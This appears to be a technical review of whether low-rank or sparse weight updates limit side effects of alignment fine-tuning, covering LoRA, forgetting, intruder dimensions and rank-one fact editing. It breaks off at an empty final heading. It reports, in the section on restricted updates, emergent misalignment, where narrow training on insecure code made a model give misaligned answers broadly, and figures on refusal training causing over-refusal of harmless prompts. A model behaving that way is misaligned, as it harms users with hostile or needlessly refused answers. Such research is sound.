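# Does limiting the rank or sparsity of weight updates limit unintended behaviour change in alignment fine-tuning?

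## The proposal and the argument behind it

Alignment fine-tuning is extra training meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests, answer honestly or follow a set of rules. It often changes other behaviour too. The model may get worse at mathematics, refuse harmless questions, or behave differently on subjects that the training never touched. One proposed safeguard restricts how training can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A low-rank update changes the weights only in a few directions, and a sparse update changes only a few of the weights. It is an open question whether either restriction also limits unintended changes in behaviour.

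Limiting the rank or sparsity of weight updates often reduces the loss of ability but does not reliably prevent unintended changes in behaviour. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that models usually lose less of their earlier ability with low-rank training than with unrestricted training. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared several methods that train only a small set of numbers, and low-rank training had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. Part of this advantage may come from gentler training rather than from low rank. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and found that unrestricted training gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than low-rank training.

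Restricting weight updates can even lead to worse conduct than unrestricted training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws and then asked it questions unrelated to code. After low-rank training, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after training that could change every weight. The results cover one model family, and some rest on a single training run, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

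### What alignment fine-tuning does to a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A weight matrix W turns an incoming list x into the outgoing list Wx, and each row of W holds the weights for one number in the outgoing list. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) counts six such matrices in each layer of GPT-3: four in the attention mechanism, which carries information from one word to another, and two in the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Fine-tuning changes W into a new matrix W'. The difference, ΔW = W' − W, is the update.

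Developers produce that update in three main ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on prompts x paired with example answers y. It raises the probability of each word of the answer, given the prompt and the words before it, by minimising −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎). In safety training, the examples typically pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *NeST*).

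Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ( τ [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

averaged over the pairs. Here π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the original, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability, relative to the original model, faster than the worse one does.

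In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule is often a second model trained on human ratings.

All three objectives reward the target behaviour, which the developers intend to change, but do little to protect other behaviour. The comparison with π₀ discourages drift on the training prompts, and harmless examples give some protection to the kinds of request they cover. Any other behaviour can change if the change lowers the loss, which is why restricting the update itself looks attractive.

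### Two ways to restrict an update

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is a small number that the developer picks before training. A reduces an input x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a correction to the output. The correction is always a weighted sum of the r columns of B. At r = 1, it always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign depend on the input.

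Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, start B at zero so training begins from the unchanged model. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing by r keeps that strength roughly independent of the rank, as He, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. Hu and colleagues aimed to save memory and storage, not to protect against side effects.

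LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank r, LoRA instead trains r × (4096 + 4096) parameters, which is 131,072 at rank 16 (0.78% of the original count) and 8,192 at rank 1 (0.05%).

A sparse update works through a mask M, a table of the same shape as W that has a 1 wherever a weight may change and a 0 everywhere else. *GEM* (2025) writes the training step as

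W ← W − η ∇L ⊙ M,

where η is the learning rate, ∇L the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. A zero in the mask cancels the step for that weight. An early version by Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, estimated which weights mattered most for the task, selected those, and kept the selection for many steps.

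Low rank and sparsity are independent restrictions. A rank-1 update can alter all 16.8 million weights of the matrix above, while a mask that frees only the diagonal alters 4,096 of them and can still reach the full rank of 4,096. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by training W' = W + MBA, where the mask M lets through only certain rows of the low-rank update BA. Each row corresponds to what the paper calls a neuron, and the mask allows updates to fewer than 1% of neurons, which according to the paper's analysis can produce refusals without the rest.

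### Three kinds of side effect

A side effect is any change in behaviour outside the target. The model may lose ability, for instance in mathematics or general knowledge. It may over-refuse, turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. It may also behave differently on prompts unrelated to the training, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful answers on many topics.

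These need separate measurements, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on refusals with plain LoRA, with LoRA masked to the refusal neurons, and with LoRA masked to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. All figures are percentages.

| | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | School mathematics correct (GSM8K) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
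|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 83.1 | 5.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 0.6 | 80.5 | 28.4 |
| LoRA, refusal neurons only | 6.9 | 83.2 | 6.8 |
| LoRA, random neurons only | 20.8 | 84.1 | 5.6 |

Plain LoRA lowered the model's mathematics score by less than three points, but refusals of harmless prompts rose more than fivefold. Testing only mathematics would therefore have made the side effects look mild. Since plain LoRA is already a low-rank update, low rank by itself did not prevent over-refusal here.

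The masked versions look much better, but they also learned less of the target behaviour. The random mask, which has the lowest over-refusal of the three, left the model answering a fifth of the harmful requests. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the model with updates masked to its refusal neurons still complied with 47.5%, against 30.5% for plain LoRA. Some of the masked versions' advantage therefore reflects weaker training. A fair test would compare methods at equal success on the target behaviour.

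### The argument in four steps

The case for the safeguard is clearest in Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They studied models trained to reason at length, which tend to lose some of that skill when developers teach them to refuse. Researchers call the loss the safety tax. Stated generally, the reasoning runs:

1. The intended change needs only a few directions.
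2. Side effects come from the directions that the intended change does not need.
3. An optimiser that may use only a few directions will spend them on the intended change.
4. Therefore a tight limit on directions leaves other behaviour alone.

The argument for sparse updates is the same with "weights" in place of "directions".

**Premise 1** predates alignment fine-tuning. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks inside randomly chosen subspaces and recorded the smallest number of dimensions that still gave a good solution, which they called the intrinsic dimension. In their toy example, 1,000 parameters are split into ten groups and each group must add up to a set total, so there are only ten constraints and the intrinsic dimension is 10. A digit-recognising network with 199,210 parameters reached 90% of its normal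 performance with about 750 dimensions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models and reached 90% of normal performance on a paraphrase-detection task by training only about 200 parameters, though harder tasks took more. Hu and colleagues then conjectured that the update to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". When they applied LoRA to two of the attention matrices in GPT-3, its accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

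This history supports the premise less firmly than it may seem to. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured intrinsic dimension depends on the optimiser and on how much extra loss the experimenter tolerates, so it is an estimate, not a fixed property of the task. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, and gave the example of a model that has to work in a language it was not trained on. Biderman and colleagues point out that the early tasks were easy by current standards. They found that full fine-tuning on code and mathematics produces updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA. Refusal may well be one of the easy cases. Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the rank on a 14-billion-parameter model and found rank 1 best or close to best for combining safety with reasoning. Honesty or obedience to a long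 list of rules could need a higher rank even if refusal does not.

**Premise 2** starts from a measurement of full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman computed the stable rank of its updates, which is the sum of the squared singular values of ΔW divided by the largest of them squared. This roughly counts the directions that carry most of the change. It was between 40 and 100 in most layers, far more than refusal seems to need, and the researchers conjectured that the surplus damages reasoning. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument for sparsity, that changes to the parts of the network that produce refusals may "spill over" into parts that serve general ability. Both are plausible explanations of a correlation, but neither rules out that the needed directions also do harm. If one direction makes a model refuse to explain both how to kill a person and how to kill a computer process, over-refusal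 is part of the intended change, and limiting the number of directions will not remove it.

**Premise 3** has the most exact support, from a simplified model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman solved mathematically. The model is a single matrix that starts as a perfect solution to an old task and is then trained on a new one. The new task's inputs vary strongly in the directions that matter for that task and contain faint noise in the others, including those the old task uses. Full fine-tuning removes the effect of this noise by setting the weights that the old task depends on to zero. The resulting matrix has no error on the new task, but its error on the old task is at least as large as that of a model that always outputs zero.

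A rank-r update has to be choosier. Learning the new task lowers the loss more than cancelling noise does, so the first directions go to the new task. Only a surplus is left over for erasing the old one. If the new task needs r₀ directions and r is at least that large, the error on the old task is at most

C × (r − r₀) / (stable rank of the old solution),

plus a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks. With five surplus directions, the bound is 5% of C when the old solution has a stable rank of 100, and 50% when it has a stable rank of 10. A tight limit should therefore protect complex abilities better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report a result that fits: on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the ability at stake was following simple instructions, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness.

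The proof assumes that the old and new tasks use entirely separate input directions, which in effect assumes premise 2. It also assumes that the new task has only one solution. Real training data usually allow several, and an optimiser limited to few directions will find whichever lowers the loss with the least capacity, whether or not the developers intended it. Drake and Eberstadt explain their misaligned low-rank models in this way. They argue that a general shift towards bad character was a low-capacity way to produce insecure code, and that full fine-tuning had enough capacity to learn the task without that shift. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a set-up in which a single rank-1 adapter produces emergent misalignment, so very little capacity is enough for such a shift.

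## What a limit on rank does and does not limit

The case for low-rank training rests on the inference that limiting the change in weights also limits the change in behaviour. Evaluating that inference requires distinguishing four properties of an update. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Its size is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its location is the set of layers and matrices it changes. Its effect is the change in the model's outputs, such as the probability of each possible next word.

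LoRA limits the rank of the weight update, and the developer chooses which weight matrices to update. It does not limit the update's size, because B and A, the two matrices whose product is the update, can keep growing during training. It also does not limit how much the update changes the model's behaviour.

Training can also use less rank than the limit allows. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on mathematics problems and tracked their effective rank, a measure similar to stable rank. Under reinforcement learning, effective rank fell during training at every learning rate they tried, but under supervised fine-tuning at moderate learning rates, it began to rise after about 25 steps. Two adapters with the same nominal rank can therefore differ in how widely they spread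 their changes.

### One direction, many inputs

A rank-1 update has the form ΔW = uvᵀ, where v is a list as long as the matrix's input and u a list as long as its output. For an input x, the output changes by

ΔW x = u(v·x).

The dot product v·x measures how much of x lies along v, so it determines how far the output moves along u. The output stays the same only for inputs exactly perpendicular to v.

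Suppose that v has length 1 and points towards something shared by the two requests in the earlier example, about killing a person and killing a computer process. A question about murder might have a component of 0.9 along v, a question about killing a computer process 0.6, and a request for a soup recipe 0.02. The update then shifts the three outputs by 0.9u, 0.6u and 0.02u. If 0.6u is enough to trigger a refusal, the model also refuses the programmer's question about the computer process, even though the update has rank 1.

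A rank-1 update changes a layer's output in proportion to the input's component along a single direction, v. Inputs inside a language model are far from random. Texts on related subjects share directions, and some directions are common to nearly all text. If v were one of those common directions, the update would shift nearly every output. With random inputs the effect would usually be small, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random input of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64, or 0.016, along any given v.

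### The same size, concentrated or spread out

Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the u's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's. The singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the Frobenius norm is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The largest singular value, σ₁, is the furthest the update can move the output for an input of length 1.

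A low-rank update can change the output for a single input more than a higher-rank update of the same size. If an update has rank 1 and a Frobenius norm of 1, its only nonzero singular value is 1, so it can shift the output for a well-aligned input of unit length by 1. If an update with the same norm is spread evenly over 100 directions, each of its nonzero singular values is 0.1, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, and it can shift the output for any input of unit length by at most 0.1.

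The two updates produce the same mean squared shift over random inputs. This equals the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of input dimensions, which is 1/4,096 for both if the input has 4,096 dimensions. At the same Frobenius norm, a lower-rank update therefore causes the same average shift but concentrates it on fewer inputs. That helps if those inputs are the ones the training targets, but hurts if other abilities also depend on them.

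### Many small updates in one network

"Rank 1" describes the update to a single matrix. Many current models have seven large matrices in each layer, four for attention and three in the feed-forward part. In a 32-layer model, a rank-1 adapter on each of these matrices gives 7 × 32 = 224 separate rank-1 updates.

Their effects also combine. Take two matrices in a row, W₁ and then W₂, with rank-1 updates u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ. With nothing between them, their product changes by

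(W₂u₁)v₁ᵀ + u₂(v₂ᵀW₁) + (v₂·u₁)u₂v₁ᵀ,

which has rank up to 2. The last term appears only because both matrices changed: the first update produces something to which the second responds. A real network also has nonlinear functions between its matrices. The combined change is then no longer one fixed matrix, and its form can differ from one input to the next.

A small change in the weights can therefore have a large effect, and a large change can have almost none. Zheng and Proutiere (2026) note in *Curvature-Guided LoRA* that when LoRA is used to imitate full fine-tuning, different updates can lead to similar predictions, while small discrepancies in the weights may lead to large differences in what the model does. So they choose LoRA's starting directions by how much each is estimated to influence the model's predictions.

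### Intruder dimensions

Low-rank training also adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, which full fine-tuning mostly does not do. To count them, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix (the u's in the sum above) before and after training. They computed the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) between each of the ten strongest vectors in the trained matrix and every vector of the original matrix. They counted a vector as an intruder dimension if even its best match fell below a chosen threshold, then added up the counts over all matrices in the model.

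The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small model trained for the study on six classification tasks, and versions of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B that others had trained on instructions, code or mathematics. LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning and rank-2,048 LoRA on mathematics almost never produced any among the ten strongest vectors. On code, however, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar numbers of intruder dimensions when counted across the whole matrix rather than only the top ten vectors.

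To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. Forgetting is measured as the rise in the model's loss on text like that of its original training. The table shows the paper's results for LLaMA2-7B after training on mathematics, as percentage changes relative to the model with its intruder dimensions intact.

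| LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |

At rank 256, shrinking the intruder dimensions to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. At rank 16, the same step reduced accuracy by 15%, so there the intruder dimensions also held part of what the model had learned. A milder reduction worked reasonably well at all three ranks. In RoBERTa-base, shrinking a neighbouring singular vector that came from the original model increased forgetting, so the benefit does not come from shrinking just any strong direction.

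LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these comparisons, even where both methods reached about the same accuracy on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA at rank 8 developed more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. LoRA's advantage also disappeared when the researchers trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the models trained at the lowest ranks forgot earlier tasks fastest.

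Counting intruder dimensions is a rough measure of the problem. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes adapting a model's features instead of adding a LoRA update, found that a layer of RoBERTa-large can have a moderate number of intruder dimensions that carry much of the update, or many that carry little of it.

### Changing size and location while rank stays fixed

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predicted how strong a rank-1 addition to a weight matrix must be to create an intruder dimension, which is a new leading direction. Weaker additions don't stand out from the matrix's existing singular values. Xie and Alanwar computed this threshold for each matrix from its original singular values alone. Across 18 adapters, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of the matrices.

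They then built artificial updates of equal Frobenius norm for about 24 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. Updates concentrated in one random direction created an intruder dimension in every matrix. Equally concentrated updates along the matrix's own strongest directions created none at any strength. Spreading an update over 16 random directions instead of one roughly tripled the strength needed to create an intruder dimension. The outcome therefore depends on the update's direction relative to the existing weights as well as on its rank and size.

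The same measurements explain the difference from full fine-tuning, which spread its update over about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest new direction in a typical matrix was below 1% of the threshold. LoRA must fit its update into at most r directions, so each one tends to be stronger.

At a fixed rank, the size of the update made a large difference to forgetting. Xie and Alanwar trained Mistral-7B on mathematics at rank 256 and measured forgetting by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on Wikipedia. At their default learning rate, perplexity rose by 4.71. Halving the learning rate cut the rise to 1.12 and the share of matrices above the threshold from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on school mathematics rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Halving it made hardly any difference in Qwen2.5-7B, which had forgotten very little to begin with.

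To test whether location mattered, they amplified an adapter only in matrices above the threshold or only in matrices below it, adding the same total Frobenius norm each time. Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they amplified the matrices above the threshold, and to 39 when they amplified those below. Only three of Mistral's 224 matrices were below the threshold, however, which makes the comparison less clean. Qwen had a more even split, with 143 matrices above and 53 below, and its perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69 respectively. Location mattered in both models, but the Qwen result is probably the better guide to the size of the effect.

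### Rank-one editing: a test case

If low rank were enough to confine side effects, the clearest evidence should come from edits of the smallest possible rank in a single matrix. Researchers have made such edits since 2022, when Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes one fact, such as the city where the Louvre stands, by changing one feed-forward matrix W. Let s be the list of numbers that represents the subject at that point in the network, and t the output that would make the model give the new answer. The update is

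ΔW = (t − Ws)(C⁻¹s)ᵀ / (sᵀC⁻¹s),

where C summarises the inputs that the matrix receives from ordinary text. This is the uvᵀ of the earlier example, with v = C⁻¹s. Multiplying by s gives ΔW s = t − Ws, so the new matrix turns s into exactly t. The factor C⁻¹ steers v away from directions that are common in ordinary text, which should keep other inputs from changing much.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) found that edits that looked precise on standard tests could also change unrelated answers when the prompt mentioned the edited subject. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, for example, GPT-2-medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt mentioned the Louvre. Mentioning the Louvre produces an input with a large component along v, and attention can carry the result to later words.

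The test for this leakage used questions about similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same. It put the edited statement in front of each question and measured how often the model still preferred the correct answer to the edited one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adding the statement after a ROME edit lowered this share from 79% to 33%. Adding it without any edit also lowered the share, from 83% to 63%, so only part of the drop comes from the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, with a cap on how far each weight could move but no limit on rank, did better, at 54% with the statement added. It was also worse at carrying the new fact over to paraphrases, so it may have leaked less partly because it learned less.

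*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same kind of failure in GPT-J. When the edited subject appeared in the prompt, the model wrongly gave the edited answer in more than half of the test cases. Correcting a drift in the model's attention reduced the errors, which fits the idea that the damage spreads through parts of the network the edit didn't change.

A few edits did far more damage. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied ROME edits from a standard set of 21,919 false statements, each to a fresh copy of the model. A single edit wrecked GPT-2-XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama2-7b in 21, well under 1% of the edits to each model. The worst edit to Llama2-7b raised its perplexity from 37 to 7,751 and lowered its accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 78% to 51%, where guessing gives 50%.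 By contrast, 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row left Llama2-7b's perplexity almost unchanged.

The harmful edits did damage because their updates were too large. ROME's software used two versions of s, one averaged over several openings to the sentence and one taken from the bare prompt. The two were usually similar, but when the subject was the first word of the prompt, they could differ so much in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J that the denominator of the formula came close to zero. In GPT-J the denominator averaged 0.04 in the harmful cases, against 12.78 in normal ones, and dividing by such a small number made the update enormous. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, repeated the harmful edits using the averaged version throughout. The table gives the highest perplexity that any of these repeated edits produced.

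| | Before editing | Original software | Corrected software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

The edits in both columns had rank 1 and changed the same matrix. In GPT-2-XL, only 5% of the corrected edits worked on the original prompts, but adding a random phrase before each prompt raised the success rate to 100%. A software fault caused the collapse, which is not inevitable in rank-one editing. But the fault could do such damage only because a rank of 1 does not limit the size of an update.

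### What later editing methods changed

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) independently identified the same fault. With its correction, GPT-J went through 5,000 consecutive edits without a sudden collapse, and 98% of the edits held at the end, against 62% with the original software. Performance on other tasks still declined slowly as edits accumulated. A long series of edits no longer tests low rank, since 5,000 rank-1 updates can add up to a matrix of rank 5,000 if the matrix is large enough, but it does show which other limits help.

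A limit on the rank of an update does not limit its size. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth in the squared norm of the edited matrix under repeated edits with a basic version of the rank-one update, and its measurements fit that prediction. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that the norm of the edited matrices in Llama3-8B rose to more than ten times its original value under MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. As the norm grows, the outputs of the edited layers outweigh those of other layers. By penalising the norm and stopping each edit once the new answer was the most likely one, they made 10,000 edits without a loss of performance on other tasks.

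*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the direction of each update rather than its rank. It collects the inputs that represent facts to preserve, finds the directions perpendicular to all of them, and projects each update onto those directions. If k₀ is one of the collected inputs and P is the projection, then Pk₀ = 0. Adding the projected update ΔW P to the weight matrix W therefore leaves the output for k₀ unchanged, whatever the size or rank of ΔW.

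That guarantee is exact only for the collected inputs. The protected directions come from a finite sample, so the projection is only approximate and some of each edit leaks through (*FedAlphaEdit*, 2026). In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. About 99% of the edits succeeded, but the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89 to 69. General performance stayed fairly stable up to about 3,000 edits. After about 5,000, the model got worse at general knowledge questions and at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

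*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) presents a method that protects the strongest singular directions of the original matrix. The method also slowed the growth of the matrix's norm, which suggests that limits on direction and size overlap in practice.

### The step that fails

The argument for the safeguard fails at its last step, from few directions in the weights to little change in other behaviour. For a single matrix, the change in the output satisfies

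‖ΔW x‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

Limiting the rank of a weight update limits only the number of terms in its singular value decomposition. How much each term changes the layer's output depends on its singular value and on how much the input overlaps with its right singular vector. The resulting behaviour depends on how the rest of the network processes the changed output.

The conclusion that other behaviour stays the same depends on two assumptions. The first is that other inputs barely overlap with the directions that training uses, or that the update is too small to matter where they do. The second is that later layers do not amplify any remaining effect. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume in their proof that there is little overlap. This is not guaranteed in refusal training, because harmful and harmless requests often share words and subjects.

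## Learning less and forgetting less

Much of LoRA's reputation as a gentle method comes from work by Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and tested what the model learned and forgot.

### The Llama-2 experiments

The researchers trained on each subject, programming and mathematics, in two ways. In continued pretraining, the model predicted the next word of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages, for up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In instruction tuning, it learned from question-answer pairs totalling 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. It went through these up to 16 times. The adapters covered all seven large matrices in each layer, at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

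The measures of learning were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which an answer counts only if it passes every test. The measure of forgetting was the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and school science, where a higher average means the model retained more. The table shows the results, in percent, after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens.

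| | Code: learned (HumanEval) | Code: retained | Mathematics: learned (GSM8K) | Mathematics: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 | 16.3 | 62.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 | 54.5 | 29.3 | 61.8 |

When trained on code, rank-256 LoRA learned 3.9 points less than full fine-tuning and retained 7.2 points more. When trained on mathematics, it learned 9.1 points less and retained no more. The two lower ranks retained slightly more, but they hardly improved at mathematics over the original model, which already solved 14.5% of the GSM8K problems.

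The mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets. Biderman and colleagues note that these pages consist mostly of English sentences. Training on text that resembles the original training data probably helps preserve old abilities, whichever method the developer uses.

### Why learning has to match

Biderman and colleagues write that it "is trivial that models that change less" in fine-tuning also forget less. A model that isn't fine-tuned forgets nothing, so a useful comparison matches LoRA and full fine-tuning on how much they have learned, then tests whether LoRA forgets less.

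A trade-off curve can show whether a restriction does better than stopping training early. Each checkpoint, or saved version of the model, is plotted as a point, with learning on the vertical axis and retained ability on the horizontal axis. As training continues, the model learns more and loses more, so the points move up and to the left. Two methods can end at very different points on the same curve, in which case stopping the stronger method early gives the same result as using the weaker one. A restriction improves the trade-off only if its curve lies further up or to the right. Researchers can also trace the curve by varying the settings. For example, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varied the learning rate for full fine-tuning, and the rank, α and choice of matrices for LoRA.

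Biderman and colleagues' published tables allow rough matches between rank-256 LoRA and full fine-tuning. All figures are percentages, and an epoch is one pass through the data.

| Training | Method and length | Learned | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, pretraining | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Code, instruction tuning | LoRA, 4 epochs | 49.8 | 63.1 |
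| | Full, 8 epochs | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics, pretraining | LoRA, 16 billion tokens | 20.3 | 62.0 |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 22.4 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | LoRA, 2 epochs | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| | Full, 1 epoch | 60.4 | 59.8 |

In code pretraining, LoRA's advantage in forgetting less shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.8 when the two methods are compared at about the same amount of learning. Full fine-tuning had learned about as much after 4 billion tokens as LoRA had after 20 billion. Most of full fine-tuning's forgetting came after that point, while it was learning things that LoRA never learned.

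LoRA does best on code instruction tuning, where it leads full fine-tuning by 18.5 points. The length of the full fine-tuning run explains only part of that lead. After four epochs, full fine-tuning had learned slightly less (47.0%) and still retained only 51.2%. Adding weight decay or attention dropout, two common ways of restraining training, left full fine-tuning learning and forgetting about as much as before, so LoRA had an effect here that these milder restraints did not.

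For mathematics, by contrast, full fine-tuning was ahead on both measures in pretraining. In instruction tuning, the two curves were close. LoRA was slightly ahead at the matched point in the table, but after one more epoch full fine-tuning had reached 64.1% on GSM8K with 59.9% retained, while rank-256 LoRA had reached only 62.5% by the time its retention fell to the same level. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics.

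The large lead in code instruction tuning also came at the highest rank tested, which is the loosest limit. Ranks 16 and 64 reached only 35.8% and 41.7% on HumanEval after four epochs, too low to match the best full fine-tuning run. The result is therefore little evidence about the tight limits on which the argument for the safeguard depends.

Alignment data usually look more like general conversation than like Python. The paper's closest test used Tülu-v2-mix, a dataset of about 326,000 examples of conversation, science, mathematics and code. On an 80-question test of conversation quality, even rank-16 LoRA matched full fine-tuning within the margin of error. Full fine-tuning had forgotten less than LoRA after two epochs, but by six epochs it had forgotten the most. Which method looks safer on this dataset therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

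### Equal accuracy on easier tasks

Shuttleworth and colleagues matched learning more simply, by using tasks on which LoRA and full fine-tuning do equally well. On all six of their RoBERTa-base tasks, the two methods reached about the same accuracy, but full fine-tuning forgot more. This is good evidence that LoRA can forget less even when it learns about as well.

However, the advantage depended on α. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank. This multiplier is 2 at every rank if α is set to twice the rank, but if α is fixed at 8, it falls as the rank rises, to 0.125 at rank 64. Both settings gave the same accuracy on the target tasks, but the models with α fixed at 8 forgot much more.

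Those models also had updates of much lower effective rank, so fewer directions carried most of the change. By the argument for the safeguard, they should have forgotten less, but they forgot more at equal accuracy. The comparison does not isolate effective rank, because changing α also changes how training proceeds, and these models also had more intruder dimensions.

Accuracy is also an imprecise way to match how much models have learned. It levels off early on an easy task, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that forgetting kept rising after accuracy stopped improving. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore have had different amounts of training past that point. This could be one reason why LoRA at high learning rates forgot more than full fine-tuning without being more accurate.

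### Later comparisons

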